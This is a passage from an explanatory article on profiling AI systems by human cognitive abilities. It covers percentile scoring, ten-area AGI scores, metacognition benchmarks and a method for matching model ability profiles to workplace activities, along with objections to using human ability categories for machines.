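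Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample in each and probably do well in many real situations. Few people would meet that standard, so a person who scored even slightly above the median in every faculty would be well above average overall. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities are correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in 11 would be.

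The percentiles can still hide uneven abilities, because each one averages over a whole faculty. Perception, for example, covers both recognising objects and counting them, so a model that is superb at one and poor at the other could score in the middle. A percentile also stops being informative once a system beats everyone in the sample.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what customers use. They note, however, that a history test measures searching rather than memory if the system can look up the answers. Their solution is to give the human participants the same tools. An assistant that saves notes between conversations might therefore earn a respectable percentile for memory, but a grader using the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues could still give it zero if they regarded the notes as a contortion.

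### Scores for newer models

The framework's three example profiles are invented, and many of the tests it needs did not exist in March 2026. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing.

The ten-area scores are also out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on their 2025 table. Adding a newer model to the table would not show the past year's most famous advance, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics and a model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same ten. The scale stops at the level of a highly proficient adult, which is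 reasonable for deciding whether a system has reached that level but makes a model's abilities look more even than they are.

Tests of single faculties do include models from 2026. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) gave 20 models six tests of how well they judge and control their own performance. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same overall, at 0.938 and 0.933. But Gemini led by 99% to 86% on one test, and Claude led by 97% to 85% on another. No model came first on all six. These are raw scores, so they don't show what share of people either model would outscore.

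*AwarenessBench* (2026) compares models with three human groups, including one with at least secondary education. The best model outscored all three groups on nine of the 13 cognitive functions tested. The median model did much worse on metacognition and self-awareness, scoring below even the lowest human group. On average, the gap between the highest and lowest scores on a function was about 9 points among the human groups and about 45 among the models. Some of this difference is expected, because group averages vary less than individual scores.

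### Matching profiles to jobs

An employer mainly needs to know whether a model's weak abilities matter for the work. Prunty and colleagues, who compared benchmark scores to a high jumper's record, try to answer this by describing models and jobs in terms of the same abilities.

Prunty and colleagues began with 18 abilities and wrote a scale for each, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (needed at a very high level). Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much of each ability every question in a collection of existing benchmarks required. Their ratings differed so much for attention and for remembering to do things later that the researchers dropped both. They merged the remaining 16 abilities into eight because hard questions tend to need several at once. This left 19,535 questions rated by how much of each ability they required.

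A statistical model then estimated the level of each ability from the right and wrong answers. It assumes that success depends on how far a language model's level in each ability exceeds the level a question needs, with the smallest margin counting most. Prunty and colleagues tried the method on 20 simulated systems whose profiles they knew, and it recovered the systems' relative strengths well, with a correlation of 0.92. But the simulations followed the same assumptions as the method, so they can't show that real models fail in the way it assumes.

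The six real systems came from Google and OpenAI, and most were small or fast versions. Their profiles had nearly the same shape. Abilities were scored on a logarithmic scale where one unit equals one level of difficulty. Factual memory averaged 5.6, and social cognition and language each averaged about 4. Planning averaged 2.0, reasoning about how to use things 1.2, and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) 0.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest system, stood out mainly in planning, where it was almost two levels ahead of the next best system.

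These differences are probably less extreme than they look. The systems correctly answered 46% of the questions involving object permanence and 59% of those involving factual memory. The three weakest abilities were also the hardest for the method to distinguish from others.

To describe the jobs, Prunty and colleagues surveyed workers in fields from warehousing to programming and kept 410 responses. Each worker chose the five most important activities in their job. For each one, they imagined a robot helper, chose the five abilities it would need most and divided 100 points among those abilities. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures received the most points for nearly every activity.

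A system's suitability for an activity is a geometric mean in which those points serve as weights:

S = θ₁^w₁ × θ₂^w₂ × … × θₙ^wₙ

where θ is the level of each ability and the weights w add up to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, followed by Gemini 3 Flash. Prunty and colleagues also varied p, the same setting that Fourati varies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place only for administrative work, and only when strengths could make up for weaknesses to an extreme degree.

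The profiles were hardly more useful than a single ranking for choosing among these systems. Workers said that very different activities needed similar abilities, and the systems had similar strengths, so the best system overall was the best for every activity. The profiles were more useful for choosing among activities. Prunty and colleagues combined each activity's suitability with its importance and found that research, administration and data analysis were the most promising places to try AI. At one company with 35 respondents, communicating and researching ranked highest.

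A more serious weakness of the survey is that people rarely named object permanence or spatial reasoning, probably because they use these abilities without noticing. But an employer can't assume that a model has them. If object permanence got 2% of the weight for an activity, a warehouse robot that forgot every box it couldn't see would score almost as well as one that didn't. Losing four levels of the ability would lower the logarithm of the suitability score by only 0.08, while the gap between the two best systems was at least 0.5.

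Prunty and colleagues recognise that importance is not the same as difficulty. Their scores rank systems but don't give the chance that a system will succeed, and the researchers recommend a trial before any deployment. Their questions were mostly text, which leaves out much of what a worker sees and handles. They also tested models without the notes, planning software and other tools that companies now add. Rating the workplace tasks themselves on the 0-to-5 scales would fix part of the problem, but the ratings would still describe what a task requires of a person, and a model may do the task differently.

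### Objections to profiles built from human abilities

That last problem applies to all these frameworks. Their ability areas come from correlations between people's scores, and without evidence of measurement invariance, nobody knows whether the same groupings hold for models. Storing and recalling memories, for instance, may be closely related in a brain but depend on separate software in an AI product.

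Which areas to include is also a matter of judgment. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities from the psychological literature, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave those three out because they want to measure the mind and not the body. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses the same theory but gives half the weight to sensory and motor abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) assesses memory and speed separately from its score for generality. Dropping the three memory areas and speed from GPT-5's row raises its arithmetic mean from 57% to 77% and its geometric mean from zero to 73%.

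Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable, but a defender can add that a list fixed in advance is still better than none. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Of the kinds of definition considered, including the ten-area one, only the one based on task performance supported the claim, because it lets whoever makes the claim pick the tasks. This was one person's assessment, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, but the reasoning is sound because people can argue about a published list before they know which model it will favour.

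Machines also have abilities that no list of human abilities includes. Burnell and colleagues mention producing images directly and sensing distance with lasers. They also note that models take in text without seeing or hearing it, and they added a category for this, though people have no equivalent. There is also no human norm for running a thousand copies at once. These omissions matter little for finding out whether a system can do everything a person can, but they matter a great deal for estimating what it could do in total. A system could be far below the human median in one faculty and still transform an industry, or do serious damage, with abilities the profile leaves out.

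Finally, few people need the whole table of ten percentiles with margins of error, which is hard to remember and, unlike "PhD-level", too long for a headline. Someone choosing a model to transcribe interviews can look at the row for hearing. A journalist can report the lowest score beside the total, which Hendrycks and colleagues published partly for convenience. "57%, with no long-term memory" is barely longer than "PhD-level expert", and GPT-5's users would have learned from it that the model wouldn't remember them the next day.
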